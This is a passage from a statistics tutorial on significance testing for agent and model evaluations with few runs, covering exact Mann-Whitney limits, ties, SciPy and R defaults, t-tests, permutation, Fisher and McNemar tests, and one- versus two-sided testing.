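The best possible result for B is that all its runs cost less than all of A's. Only one arrangement does this. With $n$ runs per system, the smallest attainable one-sided p-value is therefore

$$p_{\min} = \frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

and the smallest two-sided one is twice that, since A could also have had all the cheaper runs.

| Runs per system | Arrangements | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p | Largest $U$ with one-sided p ≤ 0.05 | Largest $U$ with two-sided p ≤ 0.05 |
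|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | none | none |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 70 | 0.0143 | 0.0286 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 | 4 | 2 |

With three runs per system, the p-value of a one-sided test can reach 0.05 but never fall below it, even if the new system costs a hundredth as much as the old one. A perfect result is therefore significant only if the researcher's rule is "at most 0.05" rather than "below 0.05". A two-sided test on three runs per system cannot be significant under either rule. Any correction for testing several hypotheses lowers the threshold, so even a perfect one-sided result is not significant.

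With three runs per agent, the result is far from significant unless every run of one agent is cheaper than every run of the other. On the setting task in the first section, A's runs cost 20, 24 and 28 cents and B's cost 15, 18 and 27. B's mean is 17 percent lower, but its 27-cent run costs more than each of A's two cheapest runs, so $U = 2$. Four of the 20 possible arrangements give a $U$ of 2 or less, so the p-value is 0.20.

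The test can also produce only certain p-values. With four runs per system, the three smallest are 0.014, 0.029 and 0.057. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level therefore has a false-positive rate of 2.9 percent, and misses more real differences than with a rate of exactly 5 percent.

The two systems don't need the same number of runs. With $m$ runs of one and $n$ of the other, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/\binom{m+n}{n}$. For three runs of a new system against ten of the baseline, this is 1/286, or 0.0035, compared with 0.05 for three against three. A single run of the new system would need 19 baseline runs to reach 0.05. Extra baseline runs are often cheap because every new system can be compared with the same ones, provided it runs under the same conditions.

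### A study with four runs per configuration

Visentin, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) state this limit next to their results in *From Digital to Physical Reservoir Computing*. Reservoir computing feeds data into a fixed dynamical system and trains only a final layer that reads the system's response. The systems here are simulated soft robots rather than agents, but the statistical problem is the same because each configuration has four runs. They compared robots with optimised bodies and controllers against unoptimised robots and against robots with only their controllers optimised. These two baselines, across four tasks and four robot sizes, give 32 comparisons, each with a one-sided exact test.

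The fully optimised robots were significantly better in 26 of the 32 comparisons. In 21 of these, the p-value was 0.0143, the smallest possible with four runs against four, and in the other five it was 0.0286. The paper gives the formula for the minimum, explains that this is why the same value recurs, and advises readers to look at the spread of the runs as well.

That advice matters because a p-value at the minimum doesn't show how large the lead is. In recognising handwritten digits, the smallest robots averaged 64.0 percent accuracy when fully optimised, 60.0 percent when partly optimised and 43.3 percent when unoptimised. The fully optimised robots' leads of 4.0 and 20.7 points both have a p-value of 0.0143. Among the largest robots on the same task, the fully optimised version led the partly optimised one by nearly 11 points, but the p-value was 0.17 because the partly optimised version's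 accuracy varied widely between runs and some of those runs beat the fully optimised robots.

Losing a run raises the minimum p-value. In one comparison, a baseline run returned no valid number, which left four runs against three. The p-value was 0.0286, or 1/35, so the two groups were still completely separated. Another comparison on the same task had all eight runs and also gave 0.0286, but there it is 2/70, which means that one of the 16 pairs was in the wrong order. The paper reports how many runs each comparison used, which readers need to know to tell these two results apart.

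### P-values below the minimum

Some published p-values are lower than the data can support. The usual reason is that the software replaced the exact count with a bell curve. When the systems do not differ and there are no ties, $U$ has mean $mn/2$ and variance $mn(m+n+1)/12$, and for large samples its distribution is close to normal. The approximation converts $U$ to

$$z = \frac{U - \frac{mn}{2} + \frac{1}{2}}{\sqrt{\frac{mn(m+n+1)}{12}}}$$

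and takes the area of the normal curve below $z$ as the one-sided p-value. The added half in the numerator is the *continuity correction*. It allows for the fact that $U$ moves in whole steps while the curve is smooth, and some programs and textbooks leave it out.

For three runs against three with complete separation, $U = 0$, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5.25}$, or 2.29. With the continuity correction, $z$ is −4/2.29 = −1.75 and the p-value is 0.040. Without it, $z$ is −1.96 and the p-value is 0.025. The exact p-value is 0.05, so both approximations are smaller than any p-value these six runs can produce. The normal curve extends below $U = 0$, where no result is possible, and its tail area there can be arbitrarily small.

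| Runs per system, complete separation | Exact one-sided p | Approximation with correction | Approximation without correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.123 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.0105 |
| 5 | 0.0040 | 0.0061 | 0.0045 |

The approximation can also give a p-value that is too high. For a perfect result at five runs per system, it is slightly above the exact value with or without the correction. In the five-against-five example, where $U$ was 3, the approximation gives 0.030 with the correction and 0.024 without, against an exact 0.028. All three are below 0.05, so the conclusion is the same. The error matters more at three runs, where it moves the p-value for a perfect result below 0.05.

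The correction alone can noticeably change the p-value. The manual page for *mannwhitneyu*, the Mann-Whitney function in the Python library SciPy, compares the ages at which five men and four women were diagnosed with diabetes. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.111, and the corrected approximation almost matches it, but the uncorrected one gives 0.086. $U$ is 3 in this example too, and seven arrangements are again at least as extreme. But five against four allows only 126 arrangements, so having one fewer observation than in the agents' comparison doubles the one-sided p-value from 0.028 to 0.056.

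Readers can check whether a published p-value could have come from an exact test. An exact p-value is a whole number of arrangements divided by the total number of arrangements, which is 20, 70 or 252 for three, four or five runs per system. Multiplying the p-value by that total should therefore give a whole number, apart from rounding. For example, a reported 0.0286 from four runs gives 2, but 0.040 from three runs gives 0.8, which is less than one arrangement and so cannot come from an exact test.

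### Ties

Costs calculated from token counts rarely tie, but costs rounded to the cent, step counts and success scores tie more often. Runs that stop at a spending limit can also cost the same. The simple count doesn't work with ties, because the table of $U$ values above is for ten different numbers.

The exact test still works if the ties are kept. The procedure assigns the observed costs to the two systems in every possible way and calculates $U$ for each assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments in which $U$ is at least as low as the observed value. Statisticians call this a *permutation test conditional on the ties* because it takes the pattern of ties in the data as given.

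Suppose A's runs cost $1.10, $1.20 and $1.30 and B's cost $0.90, $1.00 and $1.10. B is cheaper in eight of the nine pairs and ties in the other, so $U = 0.5$. There are 20 ways to split the six costs into two groups of three. Two of them give this value of $U$, since B can have either of the two $1.10 costs along with the $0.90 and the $1.00, and none gives a lower one. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is twice the smallest value possible without ties. The normal approximation, even with its usual adjustment for ties, gives 0.061 with the continuity correction and 0.038 without. A researcher who used the uncorrected version would report a saving significant at the 0.05 level, although the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.10 for these six costs.

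Many ties raise the minimum p-value further. If four of the six runs stop at a $2 limit, B's best possible result is both of the cheaper runs and one of the four that hit the limit. Four of the 20 ways to split the runs give this result, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 4/20, or 0.20. A rank test on three runs per agent is therefore almost useless when most runs reach the spending limit.

A two-sided p-value may not be exactly double the one-sided value when there are ties and the groups differ in size, because the distribution of $U$ is no longer symmetric. In a blood pressure example from the manual for an R package, CRAN's *Exact Distributions for Rank and Permutation Tests*, the one-sided value is 0.0542 and the two-sided value is 0.0989, whereas doubling would give 0.1084.

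The exact p-values in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* come from this permutation distribution, so they can't be smaller than the smallest p-value it allows. The study puts groups of agents through social experiments and tests whether small changes to the setup alter their behaviour. Most comparisons have 30 baseline runs and ten runs with the change, far more than three, but some outcomes are yes-or-no, so almost every pair is either a clear difference or a tie.

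One of these experiments is a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and may settle on a common name. With the model Phi-3, they settled on one in 27 of 30 baseline runs (90 percent), but in none of ten runs with each agent's persona described in a table instead of a sentence. Cliff's delta is −0.90, because when each baseline run is paired with each table run, 90 percent of the pairs favour the baseline and the other 10 percent are ties.

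Of the 40 runs, 13 ended without a common name. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose which ten runs had the table, and 286 of them pick only runs from those 13, so the p-value is about 0.00000034 before any correction for multiple tests. Without ties, only one arrangement would give complete separation, so the ties raise the minimum p-value by a factor of 286. The normal approximation would give a one-sided value of about 0.00000011, a third of the minimum with ties. The difference wouldn't change anyone's conclusion, but it shows that ties can push the approximation below the minimum even with 40 runs.

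The study also leaves out comparisons in which either side has fewer than three runs or every run had the same outcome. If all outcomes are the same, every way of dividing the runs between the two sides gives the same $U$, so the p-value is always 1. Three runs can be enough to reach significance when the other side has many. One model completed only 11 baseline runs of a cooperation game, but comparing those with three runs can still give a one-sided p-value as low as 1/364, or 0.0027. Three runs against three would also pass the filter but could not reach significance in a two-sided test.

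### What SciPy and R do by default

SciPy's default setting, `auto`, uses the exact distribution if at least one sample has eight or fewer values and there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation with the continuity correction. Three runs against three with no ties therefore give the correct 0.05. According to SciPy's source code, a single tie triggers the approximation however small the samples are, so the three-against-three example with one tie gives 0.061.

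Setting the method to `exact` does not solve this, because that option ignores ties. According to SciPy's manual, the function raises no error or warning when ties are present. For small samples with ties, the manual recommends passing a `PermutationMethod` object instead, which makes the function run a permutation test. With five runs per system, there are only 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, so the computer can check them all.

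Old analysis code may be a problem even without ties. Earlier versions of SciPy offered only the normal approximation, and their manual advised using the function with more than 20 observations in each sample. That limit came from the software. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney, who published the test in 1947, calculated exact probabilities for samples of up to eight, according to the web note *mann whitney*.

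R recently changed how it handles ties. For years, `wilcox.test` by default gave an exact p-value if each sample had fewer than 50 values and there were no ties, and used the normal approximation otherwise. If there were ties, it used the approximation even when the user set `exact=TRUE`. In a 2021 thread on the R-help mailing list, *about a p-value < 2.2e-16*, one user warned that people who set this option might think they had an exact p-value when they had an approximate one. R did print a warning, but it was easy to miss in a long script.

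Another post on the R mailing lists, *Inconsistencies in wilcox.test*, shows the effect by comparing the values 1, 1 and 5 with 10 and 11, then changing one of the 1s to a 2. Both times, every value in the first group is below every value in the second, so the exact two-sided p-value is 2/10, or 0.20. The old function gave 0.14 for the first comparison because the repeated 1 made it use the normal approximation.

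Since R 4.6.0, released in April 2026, the function can calculate exact p-values with ties, according to the release notes in R-hub's *R v4.6.0*. The current manual, R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* (2026), describes this as the default for samples of fewer than 50 values. The function uses the permutation distribution given the observed ranks, as in the examples above, but its algorithm avoids listing every deal.

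The same data can therefore give different p-values in different versions of R. When CRAN (2025), the archive of R packages, checked one package against the development version, one p-value fell from 0.035 to 0.026 and another from 0.018 to 0.015. The lower values were exact, so the old approximation had understated the evidence. R-universe (2025) lists a fix to another package that lets its automatic tests accept both the old and the new p-values. Papers should state which program and version produced the p-value, and whether it is exact.

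SciPy and R still differ for medium-sized samples. For twelve untied costs per system, the number in the pooled comparison in the first section, SciPy would use the approximation and R would compute an exact p-value.

Rounding error can also break ties between normalised costs. A 15-cent run against a 20-cent reference and a 3-dollar run against a 4-dollar reference both have a normalised cost of 0.75, but in ordinary floating-point arithmetic 0.15 divided by 0.20 comes out as 0.7499999999999999. A program that compares the numbers exactly will rank the first run as cheaper. In May 2026 the R Project (2026) changed the development version of its Mann-Whitney function to round to seven significant digits by default before ranking, which restores such ties. SciPy's function has no equivalent setting, so its users should round the normalised costs themselves.

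R drops missing and infinite values from the sample and runs the test anyway, while SciPy by default returns no p-value if a value is missing. Dropping an infinite value is a mistake when it stands for a very bad result, such as the cost per solution of a system that never succeeds. Visentin and colleagues kept runs whose simulation diverged and ranked them last, and excluded only the run that produced no number. In R, replacing each infinite cost with a number larger than every finite cost also ranks those runs last, since the test uses only the order of the values.

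## When a rank test fits the question and when another test is better

The Mann-Whitney test examines the probability that a run of one system costs less than a run of the other, with ties counting half. A probability of 0.5 means that neither system has the advantage. People often describe the test as a comparison of medians, but *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* presents several counter-examples, and they are easy to construct. Suppose three new systems each have three possible costs, all equally likely:

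| System | Possible costs | Median | Mean | Cheaper in 5 of 9 pairs than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | $2, $4, $9 | $4 | $5 | G |
| F | $1, $6, $8 | $6 | $5 | E |
| G | $3, $5, $7 | $5 | $5 | F |

With enough runs, F would be significantly cheaper than E on this test, even though F has the higher median cost and the same mean. The test can't rank the three systems either, because F beats E, G beats F and E beats G. A user in an R-help thread cited the statistician Brad Efron's non-transitive dice, which form the same kind of cycle, to show that the Mann-Whitney test need not agree with a ranking by the mean or any other single summary.

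The Mann-Whitney test compares medians if the two cost distributions differ only by a shift, according to *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*. Costs in dollars rarely meet this condition, since expensive systems also tend to vary more. But taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the runs, so the distributions only need to differ by a shift on a log scale. For example, if B's costs are distributed like A's but 20 percent lower, a significant result indicates that B has a lower median and a lower mean.

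Fay and Proschan (2010) point out that the same calculation can test different hypotheses, depending on the assumptions behind it. Researchers often leave those assumptions out. Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing*, surveyed 32 economics papers and found that all of them misused rank tests by claiming that one method was better without making any additional assumptions.

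### Unequal spread

An exact p-value is correct when every arrangement of the runs is equally likely, which requires the two systems to have identical cost distributions. Systems with the same mean and median can still differ in spread, which makes some arrangements more likely than others.

In an extreme case, the baseline costs almost exactly $1 every time, while the new system's costs are erratic and equally likely to fall above or below $1. With three runs each, all three of the new system's runs will be cheaper in 1 of 8 experiments. The test gives this result a one-sided p-value of 0.05, as if it occurred in only 1 of 20 experiments. With ten baseline runs, the chance is still 1 in 8, but the p-value falls to 0.0035. Extra baseline runs are a cheap way to lower the smallest attainable p-value, but they are risky when the new system's costs are much more erratic than the baseline's.

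The *Brunner-Munzel test* examines the same probability as the Mann-Whitney test without assuming equal spread. For each run, it counts how many of the other system's runs cost less, and it estimates a standard error from the scatter of these counts within each system. In the five-against-five example from the previous section, the counts are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 for B and 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 for A. The estimated probability that B is cheaper is 0.88 and its standard error is 0.113, so

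$$\frac{0.88 - 0.5}{0.113} = 3.36$$

The usual approximation converts this into a two-sided p-value of 0.010, whereas counting arrangements gives 0.056. Five runs are too few to estimate the standard error well. If the two systems' results don't overlap, B's counts are all 0 and A's are all 5, so the formula divides by a standard error of zero. The test is therefore better suited to samples of about ten runs or more.

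### Welch's t-test and one very expensive run

Welch's t-test compares means. It divides the difference between the two sample means by an estimate of that difference's standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}}$$

In the five-against-five example, A's mean is $1.196 and B's is $0.930, with standard deviations of $0.181 and $0.157. The difference of $0.266 divided by a standard error of $0.107 gives $t = 2.48$. The p-value comes from the t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails. How heavy they are depends on the *degrees of freedom*:

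$$\nu = \frac{\left(\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}\right)^2}{\frac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A - 1} + \frac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B - 1}}$$

In this example, $\nu$ is 7.8 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.04. The older Student's t-test assumes that both systems have the same spread and always uses $n_A + n_B - 2$ degrees of freedom, which is 8 here.

If A's most expensive run had cost $14.10 instead of $1.41, its rank would be the same, so the Mann-Whitney result would not change. B's average saving would be ten times as large, $2.80 instead of $0.27, yet Welch's p-value would rise from about 0.04 to about 0.34, because the expensive run increases the standard error by a larger factor than the difference. Taking logarithms of the costs first would lower the p-value only to 0.23. If that run's cost kept growing, the difference and its standard error would both approach one fifth of that cost,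 so Welch's $t$ on the raw costs would approach 1 and its p-value 0.37.

Whether a test should disregard the size of an extreme run depends on what caused it. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) timed pairs of programs on 1,538 coding tasks, running each program 30 times and comparing the times with a one-sided Mann-Whitney test. Background processes unrelated to the program can slow a run, so a test that limits the influence of extreme times makes sense there. But when an agent gets stuck in a loop and spends $14.10, the agent itself caused the expense and someone has to pay it, so the test should count the full amount.

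Suppose a system costs $0.50 in each of four runs and $6.00 in the fifth, while the baseline always costs about $1.00. The system is cheaper in 80 percent of pairs, but its average cost is $1.60, 60 percent more than the baseline. With ten runs each in the same proportions and no ties, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test would favour the system with p = 0.012, even though it costs more on average. A buyer pays the total across runs, so the rank test gives the wrong answer for a buyer here.

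On the five runs, Welch's test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.61, which is too weak to show a difference in either direction, so the test would at least not support choosing this system. But if one run in five costs $6.00 in the long run, about a third of five-run experiments (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) will contain no such run. In those experiments, the system would appear to cost half as much as the baseline, and every test in this section would support the conclusion that it costs less.

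### t-tests on two to five runs

Statisticians have long argued over whether a t-test is valid with so few observations, since it assumes normally distributed data and a handful of values cannot confirm that. de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated 100,000 experiments for each of many conditions, with two to five observations per group. This table gives the percentage of experiments in which a two-sided test at the 5 percent level found a difference between groups with equal means:

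| Condition | Student's t | Welch's t | t-test on ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 3, equal spread | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| 5 against 5, equal spread | 4.9 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 3 against 3, one group with four times the spread | 8.3 | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| 5 steady against 2 with four times the spread | 27.1 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| 3 against 3, both strongly skewed | 3.4 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

The t-tests do well unless the smaller group also varies more. De Winter concludes that there is no fundamental objection to a t-test with even two observations per group if the expected difference is very large. With three per group and means two standard deviations apart, Student's test detected the difference in 46 percent of experiments and Welch's in 37 percent. With five per group, the figures were 79 and 77 percent. If an agent's costs have a standard deviation of 30 percent of the mean, a difference of two standard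 deviations is a saving of about 60 percent.

De Winter advises against ranks at these sample sizes, but the last column comes from a t-test applied to the ranks, not from an exact test. When three observations separate completely from three others, that t-test gives a p-value of 0.021. Such a separation occurs by chance in 2 of 20 arrangements, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.10. This difference explains the false-positive rate of 9.9 percent.

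Researchers also disagree about which t-test should be the default. The blog post *Always use Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* recommends Welch's because it performs better when group sizes and variances are unequal. Derrick, Toher and White (2016) explain in *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust* that its false-positive rate is reliable because its degrees of freedom adjust to the sample sizes and variances. De Winter replies in a later paper, *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, that it is often implausible for groups to have different variances but exactly equal means.

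For agents, the choice of test matters little with five runs each. With three runs each, Welch's test loses some power. When the numbers of runs differ, such as three for a new system and ten for the baseline, Welch's test is safer.

### A permutation test on means

The permutation test that handled ties in the previous section can also compare means, without assuming a normal distribution, by counting the arrangements in which the difference in means is at least as large as the observed one. In the five-against-five example, B's runs total $4.65. Of the 252 ways to pick five of the ten costs, seven total $4.65 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 7/252, or 0.028. The rank test gives the same p-value here, from the same seven arrangements. One of them ties with the observed total, and a program that compares unrounded sums may not count it and return 6/252 instead.

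If A's most expensive run costs $14.10, the p-value is still 7/252, because none of the seven arrangements assigns that run to B. The permutation test therefore doesn't lose power as Welch's test does. Unlike the rank test, it also doesn't favour the system that costs $0.50 four times and $6.00 once. Whichever system gets the $6.00 run has the higher mean, and each system gets it in half of the arrangements. The one-sided p-value for the claim that this system is more expensive is therefore exactly 0.5, which is no evidence for the claim.

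Like the rank test, the permutation test on means gives an exact p-value only if the two systems have identical distributions under the null hypothesis. With three runs per system, neither test can give a one-sided p-value below 0.05. When de Winter repeated the simulations with permutation tests, the error rates resembled those of the rank version. A t-test can give a smaller p-value from the same six runs only because it also assumes normality.

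### Pass or fail

*Fisher's exact test* is the usual choice for comparing success or failure on a single task. Suppose A solves a task in one of five runs and B in all five. Fisher's test keeps the total of six successes fixed and counts the ways to distribute them over the ten runs. B gets five successes in 5 of the 210 ways, so the one-sided p-value is 5/210, or 0.024. If B had succeeded four times and A once, the p-value would be 26/252, or 0.10, despite success rates of 80 and 20 percent.

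On pass-or-fail data, a one-sided Mann-Whitney test that handles ties exactly is equivalent to a one-sided Fisher's exact test. The p-value for the naming game in the previous section is therefore also a Fisher p-value.

Fisher's test doesn't suit a comparison in which two systems attempt the same set of tasks, because the outcomes come in pairs. A hard task tends to defeat both systems and an easy one defeats neither. *McNemar's test* uses only the tasks on which the systems differ. If the new system solves $b$ tasks that the old one fails, and fails $c$ tasks that the old one solves, the statistic is

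$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

When the two systems' results differ on only a few tasks, an exact version of the test is better. If the systems are equally good, each of those tasks is a coin toss. Suppose there are five such tasks and the new system wins them all. The formula gives $\chi^2 = 5$ and a p-value of 0.025, but the exact p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, the probability that five coin tosses all land on the same side.

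Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, applied McNemar's test to OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They ran each task three times and counted it as solved only if all three runs succeeded. With clearer instructions, GPT-5 solved a net 48 more tasks, which was a significant gain. Kimi solved a net nine more, which was not significant. But Kimi's average number of successes per task rose by 0.141, which was significant under a signed-rank test on the success counts. The signed-rank test uses improvements from one success to two, which are lost when three runs are reduced to a single yes or no for McNemar's test.

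### Three recent papers

Papers on evaluating agents and models differ in which of these tests they use. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, proposes a reporting standard that defaults to the Mann-Whitney test and Cliff's delta for unpaired data and the signed-rank test for paired data. In a case study, Ortin compared two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each observation was the score from one full pass through the set. A Gemini model averaged 93.4 percent over 30 passes, and a Qwen model averaged 82.4 percent over 67. Every Gemini score was higher than every Qwen score, so $U$ was 30 × 67 = 2,010 and Cliff's delta was 1.

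Ortin treats the two sets of scores as unpaired, even though both models faced the same problems, on the grounds that no pass by one model corresponds to a particular pass by the other. That is correct for testing which model scores higher on these 164 problems. It does not show how the models would compare on other problems of the same kind, and a hundred more passes would not help with that. For that question, the natural unit is the problem, and the comparison is paired. The case study also tests ranks while reporting an interval for the difference in means. The two agree when the scores are this far apart, but with skewed costs they could favor different models.

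Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, evaluated agents that search software for security holes, running each setup three times. They recommend Welch's t-test together with *Cohen's d*, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the runs. Their comparison of the agents PentAGI and Strix on overall score gave a p-value of 0.0577 and a $d$ of 2.168. They count any $d$ above 0.8 as large, call the measure independent of sample size, and argue that it stops readers from dismissing real differences as noise.

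They are right that a non-significant result from three runs doesn't show that two agents are equal. But $d$ offers less reassurance than they suggest. With $n$ runs per system,

$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}$$

so a $d$ of 2.168 from three runs means $t = 2.66$, and the p-value follows almost directly from that. The two numbers are the same evidence on different scales. The definition of $d$ doesn't depend on the sample size, but the error in its estimate does. If two identical systems have normally distributed scores and three runs each, $d$ will exceed 0.8 in one direction or the other in 38 percent of comparisons. For costs, a difference in dollars or percent is also more useful, since a saving of two cents has a "large" $d$ if the runs vary by only one cent.

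The third paper, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, introduces SALE, a method in which four agents of different sizes bid for each task with a short plan. They ran SALE five times, with the tasks in a different random order each time, and ran each baseline once. To compare them, they used a *one-sample t-test*, which measures the distance between a sample mean and a fixed number $c$:

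$$t = \frac{\bar{x} - c}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

On coding tasks, SALE averaged 61.1 percent and the best single agent scored 58.4 percent, with $t = 5.90$ and $p = 0.004$. This calculation treats the 58.4 as free of error, although it comes from one run. Runs can still differ at temperature 0, which the baselines used.

If the baseline score varies as much between runs as SALE's does, the variance of the difference is $s^2/5 + s^2$, six times the $s^2/5$ used before. This shrinks $t$ by a factor of √6 to 2.41 and raises the p-value to about 0.07. On search tasks, where SALE led 67.3 to 63.8 percent, $t$ would fall from 14.36 to 5.86, and the p-value would still be about 0.004. The search result therefore looks reliable, but the coding result needs more baseline runs.

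The one-sample test is more defensible for Alazraki and colleagues' price comparison, because the largest agent's $0.36 per million tokens comes from a price list and an assumed mix of input and output, so it does not vary between runs. Skewed data can still inflate the test's false-positive rate. In de Winter's simulations, the rate was 15.3 percent with three strongly skewed observations and fell only to 13.9 percent with fifteen.

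### Which test to use

| Question | Data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a run of one system tend to cost less? | Separate runs of one task, similar spread | Exact Mann-Whitney |
| Does a run of one system tend to cost less? | About ten or more runs each, different spread | Brunner-Munzel |
| Is the average cost lower? | Separate runs of one task, no extreme costs | Welch's t-test |
| Is the average cost lower? | Separate runs of one task, some extreme costs | Permutation test on means |
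| Does one system succeed more often? | Separate pass-or-fail runs of one task | Fisher's exact test |
| Does one system solve more tasks? | The same tasks, one yes or no per system and task | McNemar's test, exact if few tasks differ |
| Does the average differ from a fixed number? | Runs of one system and a known value, such as a list price | One-sample t-test, unless strongly skewed |

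## Choosing a one-sided or a two-sided test

B's saving in the five-against-five example has a one-sided p-value of 0.028 and a two-sided p-value of 0.056. The ten bills are the same in both cases, so whether the saving counts as significant depends only on which test the researcher chose. For true mean costs $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the two tests compare these hypotheses:

| Test | Null hypothesis | Alternative hypothesis |
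|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for savings | $\mu_B \ge \mu_A$ (B saves nothing) | $\mu_B < \mu_A$ (B is cheaper) |
| Two-sided | $\mu_B = \mu_A$ (no difference) | $\mu_B \ne \mu_A$ (B is cheaper or more expensive) |

The one-sided null hypothesis includes both no difference and B costing more. If all five of B's runs had cost more than all five of A's, the one-sided p-value would be 1 and the two-sided p-value would be 0.008.

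Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, gives an example with nearly the same numbers. If 60 of 100 preferences go to one of two treatments, the one-sided p-value is 0.029 and the two-sided p-value is 0.057. Cox calls the choice largely a matter of convention and advises readers to check which test a paper used.

### The argument over one-sided tests

Someone who builds a scaffold to save money claims that it is cheaper, not just that its cost is different. Most scientific claims are also directional. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* cites a review of more than 2,700 published hypotheses, over 90 percent of which were directional. When the claim is directional, a two-sided test assigns half of its false-positive rate to effects in the opposite direction.

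Giving up that half saves runs. In large samples, the number of runs needed is proportional to $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$, where $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the false-positive rate and the power. For a 5 percent false-positive rate and 80 percent power, the ratio of one-sided to two-sided sample sizes is

$$\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(1.960 + 0.842)^2} \approx 0.79$$

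Lakens (2016) uses this figure to argue that researchers with a directional hypothesis waste public money when they run two-sided tests. With three runs per agent, only the one-sided Mann-Whitney test can reach p = 0.05.

A commenter on Lakens's post pointed out that if a change does nothing, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level leads people to adopt it 5 percent of the time. A two-sided test at the same level does so only 2.5 percent of the time, because half of its false positives are false warnings of harm. A team that wants the lower rate can run a one-sided test with a threshold of 0.025, but then it needs as many runs as it would for the two-sided test.

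Critics also doubt that researchers chose the direction before seeing the data. Hurlbert and Lombardi (2009), in *Final collapse of the Neyman-Pearson decision theoretic framework*, report a survey of the 1989 and 2005 volumes of two biology journals. One-sided tests appeared in more than 24 percent of the articles in one journal and more than 13 percent in the other, and Hurlbert and Lombardi considered none of the hundreds of tests justified. They describe how a researcher with a two-sided p-value of 0.08 may be tempted to invent a prediction after the fact and report 0.04. They would also abolish fixed significance thresholds, which would remove most of the motive for doing this.

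Krawczyk (2015), in *The Search for Significance*, found signs of this behaviour in five psychology journals. Authors mostly chose two-sided tests for the 1,376 t-tests in the sample. The main exceptions were results that only a one-sided test would make significant, such as those with one-sided p-values between 0.025 and 0.045. Selective publication may explain part of this pattern, but Krawczyk thinks it probably doesn't explain most of it.

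Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, accepts this worry and defends one-sided tests only when researchers have clearly preregistered them, that is, recorded the analysis plan before collecting the data. Hales considers them especially suitable for applied questions and replications.

### Choosing the direction after seeing the data

Suppose a new system is identical to the old one and each is run three times. If the six runs are ranked by cost, there are 20 equally likely ways to divide the ranks between the systems. In one, all the new system's runs are cheaper than the old system's, and in another they are all more expensive. A researcher who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the results will get p = 0.05 in both cases, so the actual false-positive rate is 2 in 20, or 10 percent.

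| Runs per system | False positives, direction fixed beforehand | False positives, direction chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 = 5.0% | 2/20 = 10.0% |
| 4 | 2/70 = 2.9% | 4/70 = 5.7% |
| 5 | 12/252 = 4.8% | 24/252 = 9.5% |

The researcher need not be dishonest. After seeing that B is cheaper, it is easy to believe that one expected this all along.

Freedman (2008), in *An analysis of the controversy over classical one-sided tests*, argues that the one-sided p-value needs doubling only because the null hypothesis makes systems A and B exactly equal. If B is slightly more expensive, the only false claim is "B is cheaper", and a test at the 5 percent level produces it at most 5 percent of the time. For most comparative clinical trials, Freedman recommends a rule with three possible decisions (one treatment is better, the other is better, or the question stays open) and no doubling.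 Two scaffolds hardly ever cost exactly the same, so the argument applies to agents too. But if their costs differ by a tenth of a percent, researchers using this rule will still declare a winner in nearly 10 percent of comparisons with three runs each, even though the difference is too small to matter to a buyer. They should therefore state that they used the rule.

In a follow-up post, Lakens (2016) proposes a compromise that splits the 5 percent unequally, for example 4 percent for the predicted direction and 1 percent for the other. With five runs per system, B would count as cheaper if $U$ is 3 or less, as it is in the example, and as more expensive if $U$ is 24 or 25. The false-positive rate is 9/252, or 3.6 percent. With three runs per system, this split can't give a significant result, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05.

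A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher records the direction, the cost measure, the test and the threshold before the evaluation runs start. The cost measure matters because one system can use more tokens than another but cost fewer dollars. *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010) adds the stricter condition that researchers should explain why they would treat a large effect in the unexpected direction the same as a small, non-significant effect in the expected one. A buyer deciding whether to replace system A with system B can meet this condition, because they would keep A whether B cost the same or twice as much. A researcher studying how scaffolds affect cost usually can't, because they would report a doubled cost as a finding.

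### How agent papers justify one-sided tests

*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* introduces a new agent, AnalysisAgent, and justifies its one-sided tests by the hypothesis that this agent solves more tasks than each of three baselines. For successes that a human checked, all three corrected p-values are below 0.001, so doubling them for two-sided tests would not change the conclusions.

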